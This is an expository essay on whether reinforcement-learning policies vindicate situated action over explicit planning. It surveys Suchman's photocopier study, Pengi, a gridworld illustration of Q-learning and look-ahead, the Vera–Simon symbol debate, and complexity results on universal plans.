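# Whether reinforcement-learning policies vindicate situated action over explicit planning

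## Situated action, planning and reinforcement-learning policies

Situated action is the view that people, and perhaps machines, organise their activity by responding to circumstances from moment to moment, and that a plan, if there is one, is just one of the things they may draw on. Anthropologists and artificial intelligence researchers developed this view in the mid-1980s, against the standard assumption that skilled behaviour comes from making a plan and carrying it out.

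Reinforcement learning trains a program by having it try actions, scoring the results, and adjusting the program to score higher. Training produces a policy, a function that takes the current situation and gives an action. Such policies now play games and operate computers, and some have no component built to plan ahead. The argument for situated action over explicit planning once rested on fieldwork and a few small programs, but can now be tested against many of these policies. How far they support it depends a good deal on what counts as a plan and where in the system one looks for it.

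### The classical planner

A classical planner is a program that searches a symbolic model of the world for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, then has the sequence executed. In the usual teaching example, block C sits on block A, block B stands beside them on a table, and the goal is to have A on B. The program stores the starting arrangement as a list of statements: C is on A, A is on the table, B is on the table, nothing is on C, nothing is on B. It also has a rule for moving a block, with preconditions (nothing may rest on the block that moves, or on the block it lands on) and effects (which statements to delete from the list and which to add).

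The rule permits three moves from the starting list. Putting B onto C buries A deeper. Putting C onto B frees A but covers the block that A has to go on. Putting C on the table leaves both A and B clear, and one more move then reaches the goal. So the plan is to put C on the table and then put A onto B. All of this happens in the list, before any block moves. Another component, the executive, then carries out the two steps in order.

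If a child puts C on top of B between steps, an executive that only counts steps will still try to put A on B. Kaelbling (1987) observed in *An Architecture For Intelligent Reactive Systems* that a robot that follows a plan without checking its effects is not reactive, which is acceptable only for simple tasks in carefully engineered settings. The common fix was to have the executive check each step's preconditions before performing it. Philip Agre (1988) objected in his MIT doctoral thesis, *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, that such checks can reveal that the current plan is failing, but not that a different plan has become better.

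Agre traced the planning view to a 1960 book by the psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram. They defined a plan as a hierarchical process that can control the order of a sequence of operations, and compared it to a computer program, but they also used the word for a rough sketch of what to do. This looseness frustrated Agre because almost any behaviour counts as planning if the term is defined broadly enough, a problem that also arises with neural networks.

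### Suchman's photocopier study

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman examines human action in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), her doctoral thesis and the basis of a 1987 book, and opens by comparing two navigators. The European charts a course and relates every move to it. The navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, starts with a destination and steers by wind, waves, stars and the sound of water on the hull. He can point to where he is going at any moment but cannot describe his course. Suchman argues that all action, including the European's, is fundamentally like the Trukese navigator's.

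Suchman's evidence came from Xerox, where designers had attached a computerised help system to a large photocopier. A user answered questions about the original and the copies they wanted. The system used the answers to select a plan, which it displayed as instructions, one screen at a time. A few sensors registered actions such as closing a cover, putting paper in a tray or pressing a button. Suchman videotaped first-time users, often in pairs so that they would talk through what they were doing. She then set out each session in four columns: what users did that the machine could not detect, what it could detect, what it displayed, and the designers' reason for that display.

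Sometimes the arrangement worked. Two users found that their original was too large, went back to ask for a reduction, and restarted the job. The system skipped the instructions for loading the document and went straight to the one for pressing the start button. It checked the procedure backwards from the last step to find the first unmet requirement, and the closed cover satisfied the requirements for loading.

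Later the same pair ran into trouble. They had made loose copies of a bound document, as instructed, and now wanted to make two-sided copies from those pages. Their job description still said "bound", so the display sent them back to copy the bound original. They tried to make the machine register the step as complete by opening and shutting part of it. Suchman notes that this would have worked if they had shut the right part. In another session a user loaded only the first page of a document, as older copiers required, and asked for four copies. The plan required only that the sensors register paper in the feeder, so the machine made four copies of page one and the screen displayed a message that the copies were ready. She then loaded page two, but the system's next step required an empty feeder, so neither she nor the machine could continue.

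These failures differ from the one with the child and the blocks because the help system checked the state of the machine before each display instead of blindly counting steps. In that narrow respect, it was already responsive to its situation. But it had no record of what the users had just been through and no way to hear them describe it, so it interpreted a handful of sensor changes according to a plan it had attributed to them at the start. Likewise, any machine that maps situations to actions can respond only to what it observes or remembers.

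Suchman concluded that plans are resources for action. People use them to think about what to do beforehand and to account for it afterwards, and plans are vague because the details can't be settled until the circumstances are known. Her 1987 book compares a plan to a map, which helps a traveller but doesn't control their movements. Svein (2023) summarizes the point for students at the University of Oslo in *Planer og situert handling*: "it is wrong to imagine plans as controlling actions." A study of novices at one photocopier cannot support such a general claim by itself, and much of Suchman's support comes from sociological studies of conversation and instruction-following. Her tapes of the novices do show how much work that is left out of the instructions people must do to apply them to the thing in front of them.

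### Pengi

In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, David Chapman recalls that several researchers, himself included, independently concluded in 1985 that activity does not need plans. Several designs followed, including Marcel Schoppers's universal plans, which specify an action for every possible situation. The best known was a program that plays the video game Pengo. In *Pengi*, Agre and Chapman (1987) described it as producing "complex, apparently planful activity" without explicit models of the world.

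In Pengo, the player steers a penguin around a board of ice cubes while bees hunt it. The bees can kill the penguin by stinging it or kicking a cube into it, and the penguin can fight back only by kicking cubes at them. The bees change direction at random every few seconds, so a plan to get behind a particular cube and kick it at a particular bee will usually be out of date by the time the penguin reaches the cube.

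In Agre's account, Pengi's visual system has about twenty operators. Each one either moves a marker on the screen or detects something about the screen, such as whether there is free space between two things, which direction one thing is from another, or what is moving near a given spot. The central system, which decides what to do, consists of several hundred logic gates and stores no plan and no copy of the board. On each tick of a clock, the gates take in the operators' results from this tick and the last one, and output a joystick and button setting along with new requests to the visual system.

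To kill a bee, Pengi keeps one marker on the penguin and another on the bee that currently matters most, while a third moves among moving objects in case a more important bee appears. Pengi places a fourth marker on nearby ice cubes in turn, and its gates test whether each would work as a projectile. A cube passes if the path from it to the bee is clear and the cube is not already sliding. It fails if the bee is closer to the cube than the penguin is and is heading towards it. Once a cube passes, one patch of circuitry proposes moving into line with it. When the penguin is in line, that proposal lapses and another patch proposes running towards the cube. When the penguin touches the cube, a third patch proposes a kick. Any patch can also object to another's proposal, and an action goes ahead if no objection stands. All the tests run continuously, so if the bee flies off, the attack stops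 because its conditions no longer hold.

Pengi uses what Agre calls deictic representation, which picks things out by their relation to the player and its current activity. A conventional program would label the insects BEE-34 and BEE-35 and keep a record for each. Pengi represents only "the bee I am attacking", so it can deal with any bee in the same way, without filling in variables.

The contrast with a planner is clearest when Pengi's penguin kicks one cube up against another so that it stops in line with a bee, then walks round and kicks it again. A planner's executive would make the second kick because it had reached step two of its plan, whereas Pengi makes it because a cube, a bee and a clear channel are in the right places. It would do the same if a bee had put the cube there. Lee Spector illustrates this in *Situated Activity*, teaching notes from Hampshire College, with two rules: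 when chased, run away; on hitting a wall, kick through it. Together they produce a repeating cycle of running and kicking, though neither rule specifies repetition.

Pengi played a decent game, a little better than Agre and well short of Chapman, who was an expert, but its designers had made the task considerably easier, which limits what its performance proves. Its simulated vision read positions directly from the game's internals, and it could always see the whole board. Agre and Chapman knew Pengo well and foresaw the two-cube trick when they wired the gates, so they had done some of the thinking ahead before the program ran. One of Pengi's operators also finds the cube that a sliding cube is going to hit. That is a prediction, even if Pengi reads it off the screen instead of computing it with an inner model. Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon later objected that the gates also amount to symbol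 processing, but that is a separate question.

Agre did not claim that such machinery would be enough for every task. He expected a harder version of Pengo to require an occasional plan, perhaps in something like natural language, which the player would interpret rather than merely execute. He also thought that Pengi's simplicity depended on a world whose objects mostly stay put and whose rules do not change. *Lifeworld Analysis* (Agre and Horswill, 1997) later offered formal tools for describing how such structure reduces the computation an agent has to do.

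### A policy and a look-ahead on the same grid

A small grid is enough to introduce the reinforcement-learning terms relevant here. It has two rows and three columns. The agent starts in the top left square, the top middle square is a pit, and the top right square is the goal. On each turn the agent moves up, down, left or right, and a move into the outer wall leaves it where it is. Each move earns a numerical *reward*, which is 10 for reaching the goal, −10 for falling into the pit, and 0 otherwise. The game ends when the agent reaches the goal or falls into the pit.

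A *policy* gives a probability for each action in each situation:

π(a | s) = Pr(Aₜ = a | Sₜ = s)

Here Sₜ is the situation at time t and Aₜ the action taken in it, and for any situation s the probabilities sum to 1. If the agent cannot see everything that matters, s stands for what it observes plus whatever it remembers. Training looks for a policy with a high expected discounted return:

J(π) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … | π]

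R₁ is the reward after the first move, R₂ after the second, and so on. E means the average over all possible chance outcomes, given that the agent follows π. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, the safe route (down, right, right, up) has a return of 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. The *value* of a square is the expected discounted return from that square onwards. Along the safe route the values are 7.29, 8.1, 9 and 10.

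An agent can learn this route *model-free*, meaning without any component that predicts where a move will lead. One simple method, Q-learning, keeps a table with an entry for each move from each square, all initially zero. After each move, it replaces that move's entry with the reward received plus 0.9 times the largest entry for the square where the agent landed. (Practical versions shift the entry only part of the way toward this value.) If the agent mistakenly moves right from the starting square, the entry for that move becomes −10. The first time it walks the safe route, only the last move's entry changes, to 10. On the second walk the move before it gets 9, on the third the one before that gets 8.1, and on the fourth "down" from the starting square gets 7.29. From then on, the agent makes the move with the largest entry for its current square. The entries do forecast reward, in a sense,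 but they don't predict which square a move will lead to.

A *model-based* agent uses a *world model*, which predicts how its actions change the environment. Here the model is another table, which lists the next square and reward for each square and move. The programmer can supply the model, or the agent can learn it from experience. The agent can then use the model for *decision-time planning*, in which it forms possible sequences of future moves and evaluates their predicted results before moving. Looking four moves ahead from the start gives at most 4⁴ = 256 sequences. The safe route has the best predicted return, 7.29. The agent makes the first move of that route, down, and then plans again from the new square. Larger problems have far too many sequences to try them all, so the agent needs a selective method such as Monte Carlo tree search.

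Both agents step down, and an observer could not tell them apart. If the pit then moves to the bottom middle square, the agent with the learned table goes down, then right, and falls in. It needs further experience to overwrite the old numbers. The agent that looks ahead needs only a corrected model to go right twice along the top row, for a return of 9. This does not show that policies in general are rigid, because the table's only input was the agent's own square. A policy that also took in the pit's position, and had trained on many layouts, could cope with the change as well. The copier's help system had the same kind of trouble because its input was also too limited.

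The grid also separates computing with a model from executing a finished plan, two things the blocks-world planner did together. An agent that looks ahead before every move consults predicted futures, as a planner does, but it never executes a stored sequence. It decides again at each step, as Agre asked. The situated-action researchers objected to both practices, but a machine can do either without the other.

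### Planning in training and planning when acting

Whether an agent plans while acting is a separate question from whether planning produced its policy. Suppose an engineer runs the look-ahead overnight from each of the four safe squares and gives the agent only a list of the chosen moves: down, right, right, up. The agent does no planning while acting, though planning produced every entry in the list. Training a network on the results of search in this way is called amortized planning. Conversely, a policy can learn from reward alone and have search added when it acts. Strong performance without search at the time of acting is therefore weaker evidence against planning if the policy was trained on the results of search.

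The term "model-free" describes how a network is trained and leaves open what happens inside it afterwards. A large network trained this way might have learned to represent the consequences of its moves because doing so increased its reward, and its behaviour alone may not reveal this. Researchers have two main ways to check. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read a given piece of information, such as the square the agent will enter three moves from now, from the network's internal activity. An *intervention* changes that activity to test whether it causes the behaviour or merely accompanies it.

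From the outside, though, a policy looks much like situated action. It takes in the current situation, outputs an action, and repeats the process with the next situation. It has no step counter, so an agent moved to another square of the grid carries on from there. Pengi's gates computed the same kind of function, from readings of the screen to a joystick position, but Agre and Chapman had to wire them by hand after much study of the game. Reinforcement learning learns the function from reward. The agent on the grid walks around the pit to the goal every time, although its table contains no plan, only numbers attached to squares and moves.

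## Which situated-action claims reinforcement learning can test

Four of the claims made by situated-action researchers matter here. A learned policy could support one while counting against another, though readers tend to conflate them. The *sufficiency claim* is that an agent can act competently without decision-time planning. The *no-model claim* is that it can do so without a world model. The *plan-as-resource claim* is that agents who have plans consult and adapt them rather than simply execute them. The *deictic claim* is that deictic representation, such as Pengi's "the bee I am attacking", makes acting, and learning to act, tractable. Agre and Chapman's *What are plans for?* (1988) gives versions of all four and describes the kind of plan they objected to.

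### Plans as programs, plans as communication

On what Agre and Chapman call the plan-as-program view, an executive runs a plan as a computer runs code. It adds no knowledge of its own, never rearranges the steps, and returns control to the planner when something goes wrong. They thought this left the planner with an impossible job. Finding a plan that provably works takes more and more computation as the description of actions becomes more realistic. Other agents disrupt the plan. The plan must include every detail, because the executive can't supply any. And an executive told to put A on B must find out which object is A, which is trivial for labelled blocks but can be hard for cars in a car park.

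Their alternative, plan-as-communication, treats a plan as something like directions from a friend. Agre gave three people directions from his Boston flat to a subway station about three blocks away. He told them to turn left out of the door, walk to the end of the street, cross Essex Street, turn left up the hill and take the first right. None of them knew the area, but they all got there without difficulty. The directions didn't mention that Essex Street had no sign near the crossing, that a fence forced a short detour before the hill, or that walkers could mistake a driveway or a car park for the first right. "The hill" was enough because only one hill was visible from that corner.

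Agre and Chapman found the same looseness in videotapes of pairs playing cooperative arcade games. When one player shouted "Turn left!", the other usually did not turn left immediately. There might be no doorway yet, or a monster on the right that would shoot her in the back if she turned. One player went past the turning to collect an energy pod and then came back. The player giving the instruction did not treat any of this as disobedience. Agre and Chapman proposed that people learn to make plans by talking to one another during shared tasks, and that using one's own plan is much like following someone else's. Three walkers and some tapes of skilled players can't support so broad a claim, but they do show people using instructions competently without executing them.

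In the same essay, Agre and Chapman complain that colleagues had started using "planning" to mean "sensibly acting". They wanted the word to imply, at a minimum, that there is a plan.

### What would count as evidence

Agre and Chapman held that an agent can manage "sensible, organized, goal-directed activity without using plans at all". One clear case is enough to show this, and Pengi arguably supplied it in 1987, so the open question is which other activities can be managed without plans. In *Situated Action*, a critique of the whole movement, Vera and Simon (1993) point to two systems whose designers thought they needed more than situated action. One was Phoenix, a simulation of firefighting in Yellowstone National Park. Its designers doubted that reflexes could bring several bulldozers to a meeting point or manage resources over hours, so they gave each bulldozer reflexes for escaping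 the flames and a separate planning component for everything else.

One version of the other system, a robot vehicle called Navlab, had a learned policy. Its engineers trained a neural network to match a human driver's responses to the view from a camera. The network followed real roads well but could not decide to turn left to reach a destination, so a navigator with a map made those decisions. This is weaker evidence against policies than it looks, because the network's input showed the road ahead but not the destination, which left it no basis for such a decision.

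A policy would extend the sufficiency claim to tasks with distant consequences if it did well at them without using search when acting and without having trained on the results of search. If a system performed much worse at a task once engineers removed its search, that would count against the claim for that task. So would an intervention showing that a network without search compares future moves internally.

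The no-model claim needs more care, because Agre and Chapman did not reject anticipation. They wrote that Pengi "constructs no plans and does no simulation", but they called its way of reading predictions off the screen "visualization", and they objected in a footnote when a colleague took them to believe that complex activity involves no anticipation of the future. So a policy whose responses suit what is about to happen doesn't contradict their claim. Researchers could undermine it by showing that a network trained without a model encodes predictions of what its actions would do to the environment, and that altering those predictions changes its choices. Supporting the claim is harder, because a probe that finds no such predictions may have missed ones encoded in a form it can't detect.

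Behaviour alone is weaker evidence. Vera and Simon note that a chimpanzee carried to hidden food in familiar territory will later take the most direct way back to it, whatever route it was shown. They infer that the chimpanzee has a richer representation than an ant needs. An untried short cut would suggest the same about a policy, though a policy that received the goal's position as input might take the short cut simply by heading towards the goal.

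Testing the plan-as-resource claim requires an agent that has a plan. Suchman's example is a canoeist who studies the rapids and picks a course, then abandons the plan in the water and relies on skill. Vera and Simon find this implausible. They reply that an expert dodges a rock and then steers back towards the planned route, and that a good route minimizes such emergencies. The two positions are closer than they sound, because returning to a planned route is one way of consulting a plan.

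Researchers can test the situated-action claim in a machine by changing the plan or the circumstances partway through a task. If the agent follows its plan into an obstacle it can observe, it is merely executing the plan. If changing the plan doesn't affect what the agent does, the plan isn't guiding its actions. The claim gains support when the plan affects what the agent does and the agent still departs from it for good reason.

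Vera and Simon add that most human plans are strategies, in which each action depends on current information about the situation. A strategy in that sense is a policy, so by their usage even the agent with the learned table on the grid has a plan. This makes the word "plan" as loose as Agre and Chapman feared.

An experimenter can test the deictic claim by training the same learner twice, once with inputs such as "the bee chasing me" and once with a record for each numbered bee. The two versions can be compared on how fast they learn and how well they cope with more bees. Any advantage of the deictic version should come from applying what it learns from one bee to all the others. However, its shorter description may leave out information, so that two situations requiring different actions look the same.

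Vera and Simon had few objections to this way of describing things. Vera had helped to build a model of an expert Super Mario Bros. 3 player in Soar, a standard symbolic architecture. The model used attributes such as "closest-enemy" that could refer to different enemies at different times. They report that learning was the real difficulty in building it.

### The 1993 dispute over symbols

Vera and Simon's main objection was that situated systems were already symbol systems. By a symbol they mean a pattern that designates something and lets a system access that thing, to act on it or be affected by it. Symbols in this sense don't have to be words, and nobody has to be aware of them. On their account, a driver who follows a bend without thinking about the wheel still encodes the scene as a road curving left, and that symbol triggers another that starts the turn. The link feels direct only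 because a lot of perceptual processing has made it simple.

To show that a symbolic program can also be situated, they describe one that solves the Tower of Hanoi. The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of discs, which the player must move to another peg one at a time without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The program looks for the largest disc not yet on the goal peg. If that disc can't move there, the program finds the largest disc in the way and tries to move it to the remaining peg, and so on until it reaches a disc that is free to move. With three discs on peg A and the goal at C, the large disc must go to C, which means the middle one must go to B and the small one to C, so the program moves the small one first. It then looks at the pegs again and repeats the process. Because it stores no list of goals, it will carry on even if someone rearranges the discs between moves.

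This program supports the sufficiency claim about as well as Pengi does. It does no decision-time planning in the sense used here, because it never computes what the pegs will look like after a move. Its reasoning still resembles planning in that each chain runs back from the goal to a move that is possible now.

Vera and Simon read Pengi the same way. They argue that its markers must belong to an internal representation, because they aren't physically attached to the bees and ice cubes. They also count "the bee that is chasing me" as a symbol, because it designates any bee that is chasing. If such phrases weren't symbols, they argue, ordinary words like "this" and "she" wouldn't be either. This is a good argument against the view that Pengi has no representations. It doesn't affect the no-model claim, because a marker on a bee records which bee matters now and does not predict what a kick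 will do.

The journal *Cognitive Science* printed several replies to Vera and Simon in the same issue. Agre accused them of finding a symbolic description for whatever came up, writing that "just about anything can seem 'symbolic' if you look at it right" (quoted in LibreTexts' *Symbols and Situations*). His complaint has some support from Zenon Pylyshyn, a leading figure in the symbolic tradition, who, according to LibreTexts, does not think that picking something out is enough to represent it. Wells objected in 1996 that a physical symbol system must be capable of any computation. That would exclude Rodney Brooks's simple mobile robots, which Vera and Simon had counted as orthodox examples.

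In his reply to Vera and Simon, *Situated Action*, William Clancey (1993) observed that their definition covers vending machines, cats and people, and so does little to help anyone design a robot. More fundamentally, he argued that they had confused two kinds of representation. A drawing is a representation for the person who makes or reads it. A DNA sequence is a representation for the biologist who decodes it, but the organism does not interpret its own DNA as meaning anything. Clancey accepted that people plan, imagine scenes and talk silently to themselves, but he denied that the brain works by manipulating stored items of the kind people write down.

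His distinction also applies to probes. A researcher who can read an agent's next square from a network's activity has found a representation in the biologist's sense. Even a successful intervention would not show that the network interprets anything, but the no-model claim depends only on whether predictions inside the agent guide what it does.

Suchman also replied to Vera and Simon, who had read her as denying any causal relation between plans and actions. Her 1987 book gives this reading some support by saying that plans are not "the generative mechanism of the action", but her comparison of a plan to a map supports a weaker reading, in which plans have some influence. Suchman (1995) later complained that she was also commonly misread as holding that generalisation of any kind is impossible, a position she said refutes itself.

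Peter Slezak (1994), in *Situated Cognition*, thought each camp was partly right. In a favourite example of situated thinking, a dieter needed three quarters of half a cup of cottage cheese. Instead of multiplying fractions, the dieter spread the half cup into a circle and cut out a quarter. Slezak agreed with Vera and Simon that this doesn't show that the dieter's brain works without symbols. But he thought they had missed Clancey's point, because they assumed that patterns in the head can denote things outside it, when philosophers had no agreed account of how that happens. He also thought the available evidence would fit both views, so Vera and Simon's advice to "get out of the armchair" could not settle the matter. The four claims are easier to test than the question of symbols, because an experimenter can remove or change part of an agent and see what happens.

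### Where policies and situated action differ

Even good evidence on the four claims would leave much of Suchman's argument untested, because a policy learns from a reward that its designers fix beforehand. Suchman wanted to know how people work out the significance of an action in its particular context, and thought the problem intractable for any project that must provide for that significance in advance. The photocopier stalled after a user loaded her second page because her idea of the job did not match the designers', and there was no score to consult.

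A defender of the analogy can partly answer this objection. Designers define success, but they don't have to assign a value to each situation along the way. The agent on the grid learned those values, and a network that plays a complicated game learns to respond to positions its designers never considered. But Suchman was also writing about mutual intelligibility, the way people make sense of one another's conduct. The arcade players shouting "Turn left!" depended on it constantly, while a policy that plays a board game alone doesn't need it. An agent that takes instructions from a person is closer to what she studied.

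Reinforcement-learning policies differ from Clancey's own account of human cognition in two more ways. He held that people learn in every act of seeing and speaking, but engineers commonly fix a network's parameters when training ends, and then only its memory, if it has one, can change. He also held that perceiving and moving shape each other as they happen. A standard policy network takes in an observation and then outputs an action, which is the linear arrangement he rejected.

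Having memory does not by itself disqualify a policy as an example of situated action. Vera and Simon compared the situated view to behaviourist stimulus and response, which would make a policy without memory its closest equivalent. But Chapman said Pengi was not reactive because it keeps state. A marker can stay on the same bee from one tick to the next, so a policy with memory is closer to Pengi than one without.

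Some philosophers of skill, such as Hubert Dreyfus, went further than the designers of Pengi. In *A Phenomenology of Skill Acquisition*, Dreyfus drew on Maurice Merleau-Ponty for the view that learning and skilful action need no explanation in terms of representations in the mind or brain. Justin White explains in *Hubert Dreyfus* that Dreyfus used such "skillful coping" to argue against the traditional emphasis on deliberation. Model-free reinforcement learning seems to support him, since an agent can become skilled through practice without a built-in model or a set of rules.

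One of Dreyfus's arguments fits reinforcement learning well. He points out that a learner who has outgrown the beginner's rules faces more situations than anyone can name, so nobody can prepare a list of what to do in each. The table learned for the grid is such a list, and it works only because the grid has so few squares. A neural network can compute a response to a situation that never came up in training.

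The fit is poorer for representations, because a network trained model-free may still have them. Dreyfus also relied on how skilled action feels to the person doing it, but as Vera and Simon's driver example shows, people can fail to notice a process that is still going on. Practice doesn't always lead away from plans, either. Vera and Simon report that, much like their program, newcomers to the Tower of Hanoi often rely on how the discs look. As these players improve, they tend to plan how to move whole stacks and keep those plans in memory.

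## Mathematical results on acting from stored responses

Marcel Schoppers's universal plans give robots in unpredictable surroundings a stored response for every situation, as the grid agent has. Matthew Ginsberg argued in *Universal Planning* (1989) that the store would be impossibly large for any task of interesting size. If so, the sufficiency claim would hold only for simple tasks, and neural networks would face the same limit.

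### Ginsberg's counting argument

Ginsberg defined a universal plan as any function from situations to primitive actions, meaning actions that the agent can perform at once. "Stop and work out what to do" is not a primitive action. Suppose that a robot has n sensors, each reading 0 or 1, and that every combination of readings can occur. It then has 2ⁿ possible situations. Suppose also that it has one on/off switch for each of its a primitive actions. In each situation the plan must choose one of 2ᵃ settings of the switches, so the number of different universal plans is

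(2ᵃ)^(2ⁿ)

The robot needs some physical device to compute its plan. Ginsberg considered circuits of logic gates, each with two inputs and one output. A gate gives 0 or 1 for each of four input combinations, so there are 2⁴ = 16 types of gate. In a circuit of g gates, each of the 2g gate inputs and each of the a switches takes its signal from one of the g gates or n sensors. The number of circuits is therefore at most

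16^g × (g + n)^(2g + a)

If there are more plans than circuits of a given size, some plans have no circuit of that size. With 30 sensors and a single action, the circuit only has to decide whether to act, yet there are 2^1,073,741,824 possible plans. The number of circuits does not reach this until they have about 20.4 million gates. Smaller circuits would fail for nearly all plans; those with 10 million gates can compute fewer than one in 2^568,000,000 of them. Each extra sensor nearly doubles the number of gates needed. Ginsberg's own estimate, "on the order of 2ⁿ", is about fifty times too high for 30 sensors, but the growth is exponential either way. Pengi's central system, by comparison, had several hundred gates.

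Ginsberg gives the example of a chess player who sees that attacking the queen will force it to a certain square and lead to checkmate. The player need not work out what to do if the opponent leaves the queen where it is, because he can take it and expect to win anyway. A universal plan must already contain a reply to every combination of moves the opponent might make, including the bad ones. Ginsberg saw no reason to expect a compact description of all these replies, since moving one piece by one square can completely change which move is best. Neural networks now play strong chess without search, so a description compact enough to store can be good enough, even if it is wrong in some positions.

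Ginsberg also raised the objection that his counting argument might also rule out planners, since a computer running a planner is a collection of gates too. He answered that people evidently solve planning problems by "figuring out what to do", that programs might be able to copy them, and that the world is predictable enough for this to work. He admitted that this was a delicate argument.

He accepted approximate universal plans for video games and locomotion, even though they sometimes choose a poor action. He thought them too inflexible for cognitive tasks, because the agent can't spend more effort on a hard decision. He suggested classing behaviour as cognitive if the agent can do better by thinking for longer. This test is useful because an experimenter can apply it without first settling what counts as a thought. A network that does one fixed computation per move fails this test however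 well it plays. Model-free training doesn't guarantee failure, though, since one network trained without a planner solves more puzzles in the game Sokoban when it has extra time before it moves.

### Replies from Chapman and Schoppers

*AI Magazine* published Ginsberg's article in 1989 (vol. 10, no. 4) with replies by Chapman and Schoppers, and Ginsberg's response to both. Chapman pointed out that the counting argument isn't specific to action. It would equally show that vision is impossible, because the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Vision is possible because the function it has to compute is far from arbitrary, and Chapman saw every reason to expect the same of the relation between perception and action. Ginsberg himself had relied on that kind of regularity when he defended planning.

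Chapman was right about this, and neural networks strengthen his point. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has at most 2^(16 billion) possible settings, but there are about 2^(1.1 trillion) yes-or-no functions of just 40 binary inputs. Networks that play video games from the screen have far more than 40 inputs, so they can compute only a tiny fraction of the possible policies. Training still finds good policies within that fraction, so the games must have a lot of structure.

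Chapman also replied that the argument ignores memory, which Pengi has in its visual markers. He cited a 1989 result by John Tsotsos that a visual system with no memory and no constraints on the possible images would need exponentially many components. A small amount of memory can reduce this to a number proportional to the number of pixels.

Ginsberg had also set the challenge of stacking nine blocks to spell "fruitcake". Nine blocks have more than 9! = 362,880 arrangements. Nils Nilsson had built a universal plan for this, but he gave it special sensors that reported how much of the word was complete and which block had to move next. Ginsberg objected, reasonably, that the sensors computed most of the solution. Chapman spent a day writing Blockhead, a program that copies any stack of blocks it can see. Its central circuit has 152 gates, and he showed it solving a problem with 45 blocks,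 which have 45!, or about 10⁵⁶, arrangements.

Blockhead uses five visual markers. It places the first on any block, moves it down to the table and back up one block, then moves it right from stack to stack until there are no more. The marker is now on the bottom block of the rightmost stack, which is the stack to copy. If this block has the letter E, for example, Blockhead finds an E block to use in the copy and puts a second marker on it. It then moves a third marker from there to the top of the pile. If the second and third markers are in the same place, nothing is on top of the E. Otherwise, Blockhead moves the top block to a free spot on the table, which a fourth marker tracks, and checks again. Once the E is clear, Blockhead puts it at the base of the new stack and uses the fifth marker to track the top of that stack. It then moves the first marker up one block to read the next letter,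 and repeats the routine until that marker reaches empty space.

Blockhead has no world model because, according to Chapman, almost everything in one would be irrelevant to what the program is doing. When Blockhead digs out a block, it doesn't matter which blocks are on top. Its deictic representation therefore doesn't identify them individually, so it treats most of the 10⁵⁶ arrangements as the same situation.

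The figure of 152 gates leaves out the visual system, which finds any letter in one operation by reading the program's own data, though that system's operators are general tools for finding and following things, unlike Nilsson's sensors. A more serious limitation is that copying a stack never requires looking ahead, because putting an unwanted block on the table can waste a move but cannot make the goal unreachable. Blockhead wastes moves freely, since it digs out whichever E it happened to find even if another E is clear. It therefore answers the fruitcake challenge well, but not the chess example.

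Chapman wrote that planners are good at solving problems and Pengi at "getting about in the world", and that many tasks do require people to make and use plans. He also listed what he considered the best criticisms of Pengi: it plays only one game, does not improve with practice, and fails in some new situations. He thought that an ability to learn from practice might address all three, and reinforcement learning provides at least the practice.

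Schoppers called his reply *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*. A cache stores the results of earlier computation so that a program does not have to repeat it. In *On the Size of Reactive Plans* (1996), Jonsson and Bäckström say his defence relies largely on the structure of planning problems, which a designer can exploit to keep universal plans small. Schoppers later proposed using variables to reduce their size further.

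Planning beforehand to fill such a cache is much like amortized planning. The cache need not cover everything, and Ginsberg himself said that he would not argue against planning in advance for "all the reasonably likely contingencies". He objected that the main computational burden probably lies in deciding what to do when the cache has no entry, and noted that Schoppers had so far shown only a 30 per cent reduction in the time it takes to find an existing entry. A neural network always gives an answer, though not necessarily a good one.

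### Small, fast and complete

Even if most real tasks have structure, they may not have small universal plans. Jonsson and Bäckström proved, given an assumption that most complexity theorists accept, that some planning problems with short, orderly descriptions have none.

A problem consists of a list of statements that can be true or false and a list of actions with preconditions and effects, as in the blocks example. They call a universal plan complete if it reaches the goal in a finite number of steps from every state where the goal is reachable. A plan is small if its size and working memory grow no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem description, and fast if the time it takes to choose an action has the same kind of limit. They prove that, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, certain families of problems have no universal plan that is complete, small and fast.

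The polynomial hierarchy is a sequence of classes of problems. The lowest class, P, contains the problems that computers can solve in polynomial time. The next, NP, contains those whose solutions computers can check in polynomial time, and higher levels allow progressively harder problems. If the hierarchy collapsed, all the classes from some level upwards would be the same. Nobody has proved that it doesn't collapse, but it would be very surprising if it did.

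A complete plan is easy to construct without the size limit. For each state, a designer stores the first action of a shortest plan from there to the goal. The resulting table is enormous, but if the designer arranges it as a tree of questions, each about one fact, the robot can find its action in as many steps as there are facts. A complete plan is just as easy to construct without the time limit, because a short program can run a planner from scratch in every state, perform the first action of the shortest plan and discard the rest, as the look-ahead agent did on the grid.

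The plans do have to be shortest ones. In everyday terms, Jonsson and Bäckström's counterexample is an agent that wants to open a door next to a light switch. Whether the light is on or off, its planner recommends flipping the switch and then opening the door. This plan would succeed if the agent carried it out, but an agent that replans after each step flips the switch for ever. This is a small point in favour of sticking to a plan, and the situated-action researchers' examples seldom show it.

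Jonsson and Bäckström proved the theorem by turning 3SAT, a well-known hard problem, into a planning problem. A 3SAT formula is a set of clauses such as "x or y or not z", each with three places. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies every clause. With n variables, each place can hold any variable or its negation, so there are at most (2n)³ = 8n³ possible clauses.

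The planning problem has one fact for every possible clause, which records whether the agent has ticked it off, and two facts for every variable, which record whether the agent has set it to true or to false. The agent can set an unset variable or tick off a clause that its chosen values satisfy, but it can never undo either action. Its goal is to tick off every clause. For a particular formula, the agent starts with every clause that is not in the formula already ticked off. It can then reach the goal if and only if the formula has a solution.

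Each action makes one more fact true, and there are only 8n³ + 2n facts, so the agent reaches the goal or gets stuck within that many actions. If a complete, small and fast universal plan existed for every n, a computer could follow it from the starting state and check whether it reached the goal. This would settle any formula with n variables in polynomial time, using one stored plan of polynomial size. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved in 1982 that if this is possible for all problems in NP, the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

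The planning problem is hard because early choices are irreversible. The agent's first action might be to set x to true. If that is a mistake, the agent can never recover, and whether it is a mistake can depend on every clause in the formula. Memory, which was half of Chapman's reply to Ginsberg, doesn't help here, because the computer that follows the plan can also keep track of the plan's memory, and the proof still holds.

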